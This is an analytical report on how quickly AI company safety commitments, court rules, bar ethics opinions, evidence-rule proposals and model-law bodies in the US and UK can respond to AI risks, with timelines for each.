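Anthropic has also judged its own smaller lapses. After the first year, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without standard techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It concluded that these lapses posed minimal risk. Its new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six, on the grounds that a three-month schedule led to rushed and poorer tests. That is plausible, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the lapses, but the company that broke the rule also assessed the damage and relaxed the rule.

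The policy contains some checks. Staff can report breaches anonymously, at least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions, and about once a year an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The firm does not review whether the decisions were good.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

The best evidence on whether companies keep their promises concerns an older set of eight voluntary commitments, which seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect model weights and help people recognise AI-generated content. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covering the same issues took effect.

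*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. The researchers searched each of the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. For each question, a company scored one point if they found enough evidence that the answer was yes, and zero otherwise.

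The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

Companies scored worst on their commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple. This is worrying because the commitment is meant to keep dangerous models from being stolen. But a company that scored zero may still protect its models, since it could have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some of the eleven also hardly develop models at all.

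The scores measure what companies disclosed, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A zero can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept it without disclosing that. A high score doesn't show that the promise changed anything, since a company may have tested its models before it signed. Wang and colleagues think the commitments' main design flaw is that they include no way to monitor compliance. They recommend precise commitments that fit each company's business and that the public can verify, for example through a report six months after signing.

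### The accord of September 2026

The newest commitments come with dates. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.

On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines fall about three and four months after the signing. Neither had passed by early December, so it is not yet known whether the companies will meet them.

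These commitments are easier to check than those of 2023, because the test is whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the year. They also cover SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and did not sign the 2023 commitments. But an auditor's value will depend on what it can see, whether it can publish its findings, and what happens if a company ignores them.

### Is anything else fast enough?

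The strongest defence of company commitments is that little else now moves as fast. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including US medical device regulation and the EU's AI Act. It rates voluntary commitments by frontier developers as the weakest design of the six, but includes them because they govern the most capable systems in practice. The ratings are one person's judgment, but the point about speed is hard to dispute, because only the voluntary processes, among those with known dates so far, fit within the three months to a year of warning that a restricted model may give.

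Governments can also use voluntary rules to move quickly. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up a federal review to which developers may submit a model up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners. Liu (2026) explains in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* that the order rules out any compulsory licence. Developers in a hurry can therefore skip the review, even though their models may need it most.

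Company frameworks can also give legislators something to copy. California already requires large developers to publish a framework, and New York will from January 2027, so part of a voluntary practice is now a legal duty. Copying the frameworks saves drafting time and gives lawmakers several years of experience with what the companies found workable, but it also means the companies have shaped the rules that will bind them. The voluntary and legal versions can also diverge. Anthropic handles the requirements of California's law in separate compliance documents, which leaves it free to revise its own policy as often as before.

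## How quickly can courts and the legal profession change their rules?

A single judge can make a rule faster than an AI company can correct its safety policy, and can punish people who ignore it. On 30 May 2023, Judge Brantley Starr of a federal court in Texas began requiring every lawyer appearing before him to certify either that generative AI would draft no part of any filing or that a person would check whatever it drafted against a traditional legal source. Newspapers had reported the invented cases cited in *Mata v. Avianca* just days earlier.

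Starr's instruction was a standing order, which applies to every case before one judge. Courts and the legal profession have other tools that cover more people but generally take longer to adopt.

| Tool | Example | Time taken | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing order | Judge Starr's certificate, May 2023 | Days after the *Mata* reports | Lawyers before one judge |
| Local rule | Eastern District of Texas, December 2023 | Six months after the *Mata* reports | Everyone who litigates in that district |
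| Guidance to judges | Canadian Judicial Council, October 2026 | Almost four years after ChatGPT's release | Nobody |
| Ethics opinion | American Bar Association Formal Opinion 512, July 2024 | 14 months after the *Mata* reports | Nobody directly, though state disciplinary authorities may follow it |
| National rule | Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 | 38 months so far, with no rule | Everyone in the federal courts, if adopted |

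### From one courtroom to a whole profession

A judge can issue a standing order without a committee or public comment. Dozens of federal judges wrote their own orders on AI. Some required disclosure, others required verification, and a few banned AI-drafted filings altogether. A lawyer with cases before three judges might have to follow three different rules. *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026) describes a panel discussion in which three judges talked about where disclosure rules fall short.

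Local rules replace some of this patchwork with one text for a whole court, but federal law requires the court to give public notice and take comments first. Even with those steps, the Eastern District of Texas had a rule in force by 1 December 2023. It requires lawyers to review and verify anything a computer generates for them, and states that people without lawyers remain responsible for what they file.

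Comments can also stop a local rule. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a certificate like Starr's in November 2023, received mostly hostile comments, and dropped the idea in June 2024. Lawyers objected that they already had a duty to check their citations.

Guidance to judges works by persuasion. In October 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, published an updated document on AI and digital evidence (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). It creates no new law. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) explains that the document shows judges how to apply existing principles to two problems: fake evidence that passes as real, and real evidence that someone dismisses as fake. A judge should decide a claim of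 fakery on the rest of the evidence, without accepting it just because deepfakes exist or brushing it aside.

A council could write such guidance within weeks, so the Canadian date reflects when the council acted more than how long such guidance has to take. Binding rules are following in Ontario, where the Civil Rules Committee has been drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have a text in November 2026, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

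Bar association guidance also covers lawyers' work outside the courtroom. Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued on 29 July 2024, applies the profession's existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers must understand a tool's limits well enough to use it competently and must check its output as thoroughly as the task requires. They need a client's informed consent before entering the client's secrets into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. If AI cuts a five-hour job to one hour, a lawyer who bills hourly can charge for only that hour.

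The ABA issued Opinion 512 fairly quickly because the opinion changed no rule. Changing the professional code takes much longer. In 2012 the ABA added a line to its model code saying that competent lawyers keep up with the benefits and risks of technology. The model code binds nobody until a state adopts it, and about 40 states had adopted that line when the opinion came out twelve years later.

### How a federal rule becomes law

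National court rules take years even when nobody objects. Congress set out the procedure in a statute called the Rules Enabling Act, and a proposed rule of evidence goes through these stages:

1. An advisory committee of judges and lawyers, including one from the Justice Department and a public defender, studies the problem and drafts a text. It normally meets twice a year.
2. The Standing Committee, which supervises all the federal rules committees, decides whether to publish the draft.
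3. The public comments for about six months, usually from August to February.
4. The advisory committee approves the draft, revises it or drops it. A major revision means publishing it again.
5. The Standing Committee votes on the final text, followed by the Judicial Conference, the federal judiciary's policy-making body.
6. The Supreme Court adopts the rule and sends it to Congress by 1 May.
7. The rule takes effect on 1 December of that year at the earliest, unless Congress passes a law to stop or change it.

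The last three stages alone can take 19 months. The advisory committee gave final approval to an unrelated change, to Rule 801(d)(1)(A), in May 2025, and its *Evidence Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) list that change as due to take effect on 1 December 2026.

A rule can also fail after the committee approves it. In May 2026 the committee voted 7–2 to make it harder for prosecutors to tell juries about a defendant's past convictions. Furman, the committee's chair, reported that 14 of the 15 public commenters strongly supported the change and that the Justice Department had voted for it. Then the Judicial Conference's executive arm intervened and the department withdrew its support, according to Law360's *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag*.

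### What Rule 707 would do

Suppose a police officer runs a photograph through facial recognition software and testifies that the software matched it to the defendant, but does not know how the software works. If a human expert had compared the faces, Rule 702 would require the prosecution to show that the expert's methods were reliable. The rule does not clearly apply when the opinion comes from software and no expert testifies.

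Rule 707 would close this gap by requiring the side offering AI output to show that the output helps the judge or jury, is based on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. The committee considered extending Rule 702 instead, but it had amended that rule as recently as 2023 and thought a passage about machines would be too specific for it.

| Date | What happened |
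|---|---|
| October 2023 | The committee took up AI |
| November 2024 | It considered a first proposal |
| May 2025 | It voted to seek public comment |
| June 2025 | The Standing Committee agreed to publication |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | The public commented |
| 7 May 2026 | The committee redrafted the rule and declined to send it forward |
| 15 October 2026 | It met in Boston, with outside experts invited |

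*Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to seek comments on the rule. Furman explains that the committee did not presume the rule would go forward and hoped the comments would show whether anyone needed it.

A federal government shutdown then slowed the work. When the committee met in November 2025, the courts had put staff on unpaid leave. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues* (2025) reports that participants mentioned several times that the shutdown was hindering progress. They still agreed on some tentative changes, including a note suggesting that judges warn juries about machine evidence, much as they may do for expert witnesses, according to the committee's December 2025 *Report to the Standing Committee*.

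The committee held two hearings in January 2026 and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). These exposed a deeper disagreement. Some people thought AI evidence should never be admitted without an expert to explain it. Others thought that good test results could be enough, and that an expert might one day be unnecessary. As a compromise, the redraft lets a judge do without an expert in exceptional circumstances, if other proof shows that the output is reliable.

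The redraft differs so much from the published version that the committee would have to publish the new version for comment too. In May it chose to consult technology experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. If the committee approves a new text for comment by the spring of 2027 and nothing goes wrong in the later stages described above, the rule would take effect on 1 December 2029, more than six years after the committee took up the subject. The original text could have taken effect in December 2027.

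Even that may be optimistic. The committee had neither adopted nor republished the rule by early December 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported in the autumn that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### Had the problem arrived?

Williams reports that the Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposed Rule 707 addressed speculative future needs. One witness in the committee's *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) had found no case in which a party offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) added a reason to wait in its *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), arguing that states tend to copy the federal rules, so a mistake in Rule 707 would spread and be difficult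 to correct as technology changes.

Other opponents thought the rule would do harm. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable machine evidence, because it describes how to offer such evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

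Supporters of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 included the American College of Trial Lawyers. According to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, the College wanted to stop parties from using AI to bypass the safeguards for human experts. The retired judge Paul Grimm and the computer scientist and lawyer Maura Grossman hadn't planned to comment, but they wrote to the committee in support because so many other comments were negative (Grimm and Grossman, 2026).

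The two sides were partly talking about different technologies. The witness who found no cases had looked for cases involving generative AI, such as chatbots, whereas many of the rule's supporters were worried about facial recognition and other software that police already use. The lack of cases is also weak evidence, because if no rule clearly forbids such testimony, defence lawyers have less reason to object, and without an objection there is no ruling to find.

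The law professor Jeffrey Bellin agrees that the rules have a gap but proposes a different fix. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he thinks the existing rules mostly work, but none squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. In the title of his article, Bellin proposes a "hearsay solution", which would build on the rules against repeating in court what someone said elsewhere. The committee thought the hearsay rule was unlikely to apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a machine.

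The supporters argue more convincingly that the gap exists. Opponents fairly point out that six years of work might produce a rule suited to the AI of 2025, but that is mainly a reason to base the rule on reliability in general, as the committee has tried to do.

### The deepfake rule in reserve

Rule 707 covers evidence known to be AI output. Draft Rule 901(c) covers evidence that one side says is fake, such as an audio clip in which a business partner seems to confess to fraud.

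Under the present rule, the woman who offers the clip needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Someone who knows the partner's voice could supply that. The draft adds two steps:

1. The partner must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated some or all of the clip. Simply calling it a deepfake won't do.
2. If the partner succeeds, the woman must convince the judge that the clip is more likely than not authentic. A witness who recognises the voice will not usually be enough, because a good clone would fool the witness too.

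The first step protects honest litigants from the "liar's dividend", the advantage liars gain when everyone knows recordings can be faked. But an honest partner may find it too hard to pass. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) describes warnings from OpenAI and Meta as the committee considered its drafts in October. If no tool can reliably detect a fake, the partner has to find other evidence, such as proof that they were elsewhere when the recording was supposedly made. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, expects a recording's history to matter increasingly, which favours whoever holds the original files.

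The draft does have the advantage of not depending on a particular detection method. *Deepfakes in Court*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, calls the contest between forgers and detectors a cat-and-mouse game, so a rule that named an approved detector would soon be out of date.

The committee has kept the draft in reserve because it has seen few deepfakes. In a survey of 931 federal judges, 15 (about 1.6%) had dealt with the issue. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argued in 2020 that courts already have the tools they need, and still thought so in June 2026, according to Starling Lab (2026).

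The survey can count only the deepfakes that somebody questioned, and one reply to it describes the kind of case this can miss. An informant in Texas gave the government fabricated recordings that were convincing enough to get a person indicted. The government later dropped the case without explaining why, and the fabrication was revealed in open court only at the informant's sentencing for obstruction. Brinsa, who traced the case, stresses that nobody has established that AI made the recordings. But they got past prosecutors and a grand jury, and no public record suggests that a forensic examination caught them.

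Judge Victoria Kolakowski dismissed a California housing dispute after noticing that a witness in a video had a monotone voice, a fuzzy face and repetitive twitches. Risk & Insurance's *AI-Generated Evidence Reaches Courts, Judges Sound Alarm* describes the case as apparently the first in which someone submitted a deepfake video as authentic evidence. The existing rules were enough because the fake was poor, but they will help less when a judge can't see anything wrong.

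Even with the draft ready, the later stages would take years. If the committee decided in May 2027 that it needed the rule, the draft could be published in August and the rule could take effect in December 2029, 31 months after the decision. Waiting is reasonable while cases are rare, but if convincing fakes became common within a year, judges would have to work without the rule for a long time.

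### An emergency rule that needs only a declaration

Civil Rule 87 shows how a court system can also shorten the last stages of a rule change. The pandemic closed courthouses in March 2020, and Congress told the Judicial Conference to consider rules for future emergencies. Rule 87 took effect on 1 December 2023, 44 months after the closures and about half a year after the federal public health emergency ended.

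Courts should be able to respond faster to the next emergency. The rule lets the Judicial Conference declare a civil rules emergency when extraordinary circumstances affecting public health, safety or access to a court substantially impair that court's work. Rules prepared in advance then apply at once, for up to 90 days at a time. They let judges approve other ways of delivering legal papers to a defendant and extend some deadlines that are normally fixed.

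The committee could not use Rule 87 to respond to a surge in deepfakes, because the rule covers only a few procedures and the evidence rules have no emergency rule of their own. But Rule 87 has completed every stage that draft Rule 901(c) has yet to begin, so it is a far better example of a standby rule.

### How judges fill the gaps

Judges have to decide their cases whether or not a rule exists. In *Park v. Kim* in January 2024, a federal appeals court in New York referred a lawyer for discipline after she cited a case that ChatGPT had invented. The court noted that other courts were writing rules on AI but said lawyers needed no such rule to know that their filings must be accurate.

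Canadian courts have done the same with claims that evidence is fake. In *R. v. Medow* in 2025, an Ontario judge accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. The Canadian guidance cites this decision, so one trial judge's reasoning became advice to judges across the country within about a year.

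But a binding precedent requires an appeal, and the losing side usually can't appeal a decision about evidence until the trial is over. The appeal then commonly takes most of a year in the federal courts, and sometimes much longer.

*Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities* (Delfino, 2025) describes an Arizona case in which the family of Christopher Pelkey, who had died in a road rage shooting, played an almost four-minute video at his killer's sentencing in May 2025. In the video, an AI likeness of Pelkey addressed the court. By mid-October 2026, IBTimes UK had reported that an Arizona court had overturned a sentence in a case with an AI-generated victim video. This seems to be the same case, and if so, the correction took up to 17 months.

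Case law also depends on who sues, objects and appeals. Parties who settle produce no precedent, and appeal courts usually defer to trial judges on evidence, so nobody can schedule when a precedent will fill a gap in the law for everyone. Expert summaries of the law can help judges agree sooner, though the experts work to their own timetables.

### Which AI risks this layer can reach

These rules bind only judges, lawyers and litigants, so they are limited to harms such as invented citations, forged recordings, false claims of forgery, unreliable machine evidence and careless handling of clients' secrets. Most of these harms build up gradually, and in most cases the judge can punish someone in the courtroom. Standing orders and Opinion 512 addressed invented citations within the roughly two years it took for the problem to become serious.

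A weak point of bar association rules is that they don't cover people without lawyers. These people have no licence to lose, though a judge can still fine them or dismiss their case.

The rules of courts and the legal profession place almost no constraints on AI developers. Engineers need no licence to train a model, and no professional body can suspend them for releasing a dangerous one. Codes of legal ethics and rules of evidence cannot make a company test whether a model can help people build weapons, protect its weights from theft or slow down research that AI is accelerating.

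Evidence rules can give some developers a reason to behave better. Under the note to the redrafted Rule 707, judges are to ask whether independent evaluators have tested a system and whether the other side can get access to it. A company that sells facial recognition to the police would then have a commercial reason to allow such tests. This wouldn't affect developers whose products are never used as evidence.

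Lawsuits reach developers directly but slowly. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright in December 2023, and outsiders were still filing arguments in the combined litigation in autumn 2026, according to Law360's *More Amicus Briefs Flood NYT, OpenAI Copyright Case*.

A judge can act much faster, within days, by issuing a temporary restraining order that forbids a company to do something. But someone with a legal claim has to ask for the order and show that serious harm is imminent. If only the developer has tested a dangerous model, the people at risk would usually not know that they needed to go to court, or have the evidence to support their request.

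## How long do model laws and restatements take to change the law?

Law reform bodies usually take two to eleven years to write a model law or a restatement. A court or legislature then has to adopt the text, which has taken from a few weeks to more than a decade.

Model laws and restatements matter for AI because judges have few precedents. If a warehouse robot crushes a worker's hand, the worker could sue the robot's maker, the company that trained its AI model, the firm that adapted the model, or the warehouse. An expert text can give judges in fifty states the same starting point before many such cases have come to court.

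Two American bodies write many of the model laws and restatements. The American Law Institute (ALI) is a private society of judges, lawyers and professors that writes mainly for courts. The Uniform Law Commission (ULC) drafts statutes for state legislatures, and each state decides how to appoint its commissioners.

### How the American Law Institute writes a restatement

One or more Reporters, usually law professors, write the text in instalments. According to the American Law Institute's *Project Life Cycle*, each instalment goes through these stages:

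1. Expert advisers and a group of interested members review a first draft.
2. The Reporters revise it for the Council, the institute's governing body, which can send it back or pass it on to the members.
3. The members debate the draft at their annual meeting in May and vote on it.
4. Anything the members don't approve goes back to the Reporters.

The members vote only once a year, so a draft that isn't ready in May normally waits another 12 months. A change of plan can cause a much longer delay. The ALI Adviser, a site the institute runs, describes a liability insurance project that produced its first draft in 2011. Members approved two chapters in 2013. The next year the Council turned the project from principles into a restatement, so the Reporters had to rework both chapters, and members didn't approve them again until 2016. The final vote came in May 2018. By then, the section on the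 plain meaning of insurance policies had been in 14 earlier drafts.

Other projects have taken as long or longer. The American Law Institute began a restatement on remedies for injuries in 2019 and approved the last parts in May 2026, according to its *ALI Reporter* (2026). The institute's copyright restatement ran from 2014 to May 2025, according to a press release on Kip Currier's copyright blog.

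Lawyers and judges can cite a part of the text as soon as the members approve it. The Supreme Court of Hawaii has already adopted the remedies project's approach to punitive damages, although the institute has yet to publish the official volume. Most states adopted the rule in section 402A of the second restatement of torts within about a decade of its publication in 1965. That rule made sellers liable for injuries from defective products even if they had taken every care.

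### The institute's AI project

In October 2024 the Council of the American Law Institute (ALI) approved the launch of a project to write principles on civil liability for AI. In the institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the project's Reporter, Mark Geistfeld of New York University, explained that courts had not decided enough AI cases for a restatement. Principles can address legislatures and agencies as well as courts, and they can cover areas with little settled law.

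The project covers bodily injury and property damage. It leaves out copyright, defamation and privacy, which have their own restatements. It would therefore cover the robot accident, but probably not a theft of money by an AI agent. Geistfeld expected the hardest questions to come from systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and from long supply chains in which several firms shape one product.

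The American Law Institute's members did not vote on an AI draft in May 2026. The project's advisers and interested members met online on 26 June to discuss a draft, according to the institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, and the project was still under way in early December. The next chance for a vote, which might cover only a few chapters, is the annual meeting in May 2027, 31 months after the launch. If the project takes as long as the one on remedies, it will finish in 2031.

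This could still be soon enough for accidents that accumulate gradually, since courts can use each part as it appears. It is much too slow for a dangerous capability that spreads within a year of its discovery. Expecting to be held liable can make a developer more careful beforehand, but the institute hasn't yet said what a careful developer has to do.

### How a uniform act reaches the statute book

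A standing committee of the ULC screens suggestions and usually recommends a study committee to consider whether a uniform act is needed and feasible. If the ULC's Executive Committee agrees, it appoints a drafting committee. Outside experts can attend and comment, but only the commissioners on the committee can vote.

The Commonwealth of Virginia's *Report of the Commissioners for the Promotion of Uniformity of Legislation* (2026) explains that the bylaws of the Uniform Law Commission (ULC) require at least two years of drafting and two readings at annual meetings. At these meetings, which last about a week each July, the full commission of more than 300 unpaid lawyers debates the drafts line by line. Each state then casts one vote. An act needs at least 20 votes in favour, according to the ULC's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026).

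A finished uniform act then goes to the state legislatures, which can amend, reject or ignore it. The Uniform Law Commission and the American Law Institute wrote the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales, payments and secured loans. It took 10 years to draft and another 14 to pass across the country. Revising a single article of that code takes four years on average. The Virginia report lists two uniform acts that came before the state's legislature in 2025. One failed there, and the governor vetoed the bill containing the other.

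### What became of the commission's AI committee

In September 2023 the ULC announced a study committee on state governments' use of AI. The committee's task was to consider an act covering how states buy AI tools, audit them, prevent bias and handle appeals. CDIA, a trade association for consumer data companies, quotes the task in full.

States acted on government use of AI without waiting for the Uniform Law Commission. The Commission's April 2024 committee memo, *Survey of the Legal Landscape on the Government Use of AI*, describes pending bills on government purchases of AI in California, Illinois and New York. One New York bill would have banned such purchases unless a law specifically authorised them. Arizona had already passed a law to fund chatbots for contact with law enforcement, and several other states had set up or proposed study commissions.

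The committee was still on the Uniform Law Commission's *Study Committees* list in April 2026, 31 months after the announcement. A month later, the commission's *Drafting Committees* list had no committee on the subject. The agenda for the commission's July 2026 meeting listed seven acts, none of them about AI, and commissioners approved four, according to Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026). So the study has not led to a model law, or even a drafting project, in its first three years. If the commission appointed drafters in early 2027, the final vote would probably be in July 2029 because of the two-year rule.

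A drafting committee on pornographic deepfakes has stalled too. The ULC lists it as "not currently active". President Trump signed a federal law against such images in May 2025, which may have made the project less urgent.

One argument for waiting is that a uniform act is hard to update once the states have passed it, because each legislature has to pass the changes again. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees* (2025) notes that 52 jurisdictions adopted its 1979 trade secrets act, which the ULC amended in 1985 and then left unchanged for 40 years. A model AI law based on the chatbots of 2023 could have remained in force long after those chatbots were obsolete.

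While the ULC waits, legislators can turn to more partisan groups. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings together conservative state legislators and businesses, has a *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act*. It would create an office to find and remove regulatory barriers to AI, and let companies reach agreements with the state on how rules apply to them.

The ULC sometimes tries to move faster. In February 2026 it announced a "fast track" project with the ALI on who should bear the loss from fraudulent cheques and wire transfers. A single committee can both study the problem and draft changes to the commercial code, which avoids the usual wait between the two stages. However, a professor from Stetson University became a Reporter for the project only that summer, and the university still called it a study committee. The project is not yet evidence that the ULC can produce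 changes more quickly.

### Three technology acts and their fates

States have adopted the ULC's acts on earlier technologies at very different speeds. The table gives the approximate number of states that had passed each of three acts by the end of the first, second and third calendar years after the ULC approved it.

| Act | Approved | After one year | After two years | After three years | Later |
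|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | July 1999 | 23 (2000) | 38 (2001) | 40 (2002) | 49 by 2021, all except New York |
| Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act | July 1999 | 2 (2000) | 2 (2001) | 2 (2002) | Still 2 |
| Commercial code amendments on digital assets | July 2022 | 11 (2023) | About two dozen (2024) | More than 30 (2025) | Adoption continuing |

The Electronic Transactions Act bars anyone from refusing to recognise a contract or signature just because it is electronic, and otherwise leaves contract law as it was. Most businesses wanted this modest change, and it burdened almost nobody. Congress also helped with its own electronic signatures law of June 2000, which allowed states to replace the main federal rules by passing the ULC's official text.

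The act has also aged well. It lets computer programs form contracts even if no person reviews what they agree to. In the official comments from 1999, the drafters considered that AI might one day let such programs act autonomously, and suggested that courts could then read the definition of an "electronic agent" to include them. The drafters could hardly have described today's AI agents in detail, but they didn't need to because their definition was broad.

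The Computer Information Transactions Act covered software licences and access to online information. The ULC and the ALI began it as a joint project to add an article to the commercial code, but the ALI withdrew in 1999 and the ULC went ahead alone. The act made it easier for sellers to enforce licence terms that customers saw only after paying. Its first version also allowed sellers, within limits, to disable a customer's software remotely during a dispute.

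Consumer groups, libraries, insurers and many state attorneys general opposed the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act. Virginia and Maryland passed it in 2000, while Iowa, North Carolina, West Virginia and Vermont passed laws to shield their residents from contracts that relied on it. The Uniform Law Commission softened the text in 2002, failed to win the American Bar Association's endorsement in early 2003, and stopped promoting the act that August.

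The 2022 amendments address the narrower question of how someone who buys a digital asset such as a bitcoin, or accepts it as security for a loan, can be sure that nobody else has a better claim to it. They give priority to a person who has "control" of the asset, defined by what the person can do with it. The two bodies began work in 2019, ten years after Bitcoin appeared.

Though the amendments were technical, they ran into political objections in South Dakota. The governor vetoed them in March 2023, arguing that they could prepare the way for a government digital currency, and the state passed a version only in 2024. New York passed the amendments in December 2025. Alaska's legislature was still considering them in April 2026, according to an automated summary in Citizen Portal's *Committee hears SB 252 to update Alaska's UCC* (2026).

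The two 1999 acts are useful to compare because the same organisation approved them at the same meeting and offered them to the same legislatures. They differed mainly in who would lose: the first removed a legal doubt without favouring either side of a contract, while the second gave sellers advantages at their customers' expense and lost the ALI's backing. The 2022 amendments fit the pattern, as most states adopted them fairly quickly once they had a text that served both lenders and borrowers. However, only the first 1999 act had help from Congress, and three acts are a small sample.

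This is a bad sign for uniform laws on AI liability. Any liability rule must decide who pays for the worker's crushed hand, so it will have opponents with money at stake. A model law on a neutral question, such as how to label AI-generated records, should be easier to enact.

### The British shortcut

The fastest expert text changed the law less than four weeks after publication because it didn't need legislation. In 2019 nobody was certain that English law treated a bitcoin as property. For centuries the law had divided property into things you could physically possess, like a horse, and rights you could enforce in court, like a debt, and a bitcoin is neither. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a small group of judges and lawyers, consulted the public that May and published a statement on 18 November concluding that cryptoassets could be property under existing principles.

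On 13 December, in *AA v Persons Unknown*, a High Court judge had to decide whether bitcoins were property. Hackers had locked a Canadian company's computers, its insurer had paid about $950,000 in bitcoin to recover them, and investigators had traced most of the money to an account at an exchange. The insurer wanted an order freezing the bitcoins as its property. The judge acknowledged that the statement was not law but found its reasoning convincing and granted the order, and other courts followed.

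Parliament took much longer. The Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, recommended a statute in June 2023, and the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act became law on 2 December 2025. The Act confirms that something can be property even if it fits neither old category. Six years had passed since the statement, but people whose cryptoassets were stolen could rely on the courts for almost all of that time.

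The taskforce has since tried the same approach with AI. It published a draft statement on liability for AI harms and took comments until 13 February 2026. The law firm HSF Kramer summarises its main conclusions:

- An AI system isn't a legal person, so only people and companies can be liable for what it does.
- Courts can usually treat AI as a tool and apply the ordinary law of negligence to whoever controls it.
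- If nobody can tell why a system caused harm, courts could adapt the exceptions they made for asbestos victims who could not prove which exposure made them ill.
- The UK's strict liability law for defective products probably doesn't cover AI software that isn't part of a physical product.
- A developer will very rarely be liable for someone else's deliberate misuse of its model. A possible exception is a developer that creates a model known to be capable of certain harms without suitable safeguards.

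The last two conclusions show the limits of the method. The taskforce explains what the law probably is but does not propose policy. If existing law leaves most victims of misuse without a claim against the developer, stating that law clearly only makes the gap easier to see. HSF Kramer reported that the Law Commission planned to consult on reforming product liability, including for software, in the second half of 2026.

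The cryptoasset statement also had lucky timing, because a suitable case reached a judge almost at once, and the statement addressed a yes-or-no question. Many AI cases will depend on their facts, such as how much testing was reasonable, and judges will need several decisions to agree on an answer.

### A model law for contracts between machines

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model laws for countries. It adopted one on automated contracting in July 2024, after a working group took up the subject in 2022.

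Suppose a retailer's AI agent orders 10,000 printers from a supplier's AI agent when the retailer needs ten. Under the model law, the contract isn't invalid just because no person reviewed it. Unless the companies have agreed otherwise, the law attributes the order to the retailer, because the retailer used the system for that purpose. But the supplier can't hold the retailer to the order if the retailer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the retailer didn't expect it.

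Two years is quick for an international text, and the subject helped. Like the Electronic Transactions Act, the model law removes doubts that trouble both buyers and sellers. It is also not tied to any particular kind of AI. UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce has influenced legislation in more than 80 countries, but over almost three decades. Singapore was among the first to use it, in 1998. The new model law is narrower than its title may suggest, since it settles disputes between contracting parties and has no rules on whether an AI system is safe.

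### Do these bodies make policy without a mandate?

The ALI is unelected, and critics accuse it of using restatements to change the law while claiming to describe it. The American Tort Reform Association (ATRA), which lobbies for limits on lawsuits and so has an interest in the outcome, argues in *American Law Institute* that the institute has shifted over the past decade from scholarship to advocacy for wider liability. Others share the complaint. The *Letter to ALI on Copyright Restatement Project* (2026) quotes five members of Congress who objected in 2019 that courts should follow the text and history of the copyright statute. The letter also asks whether so many resignations from a project are typical.

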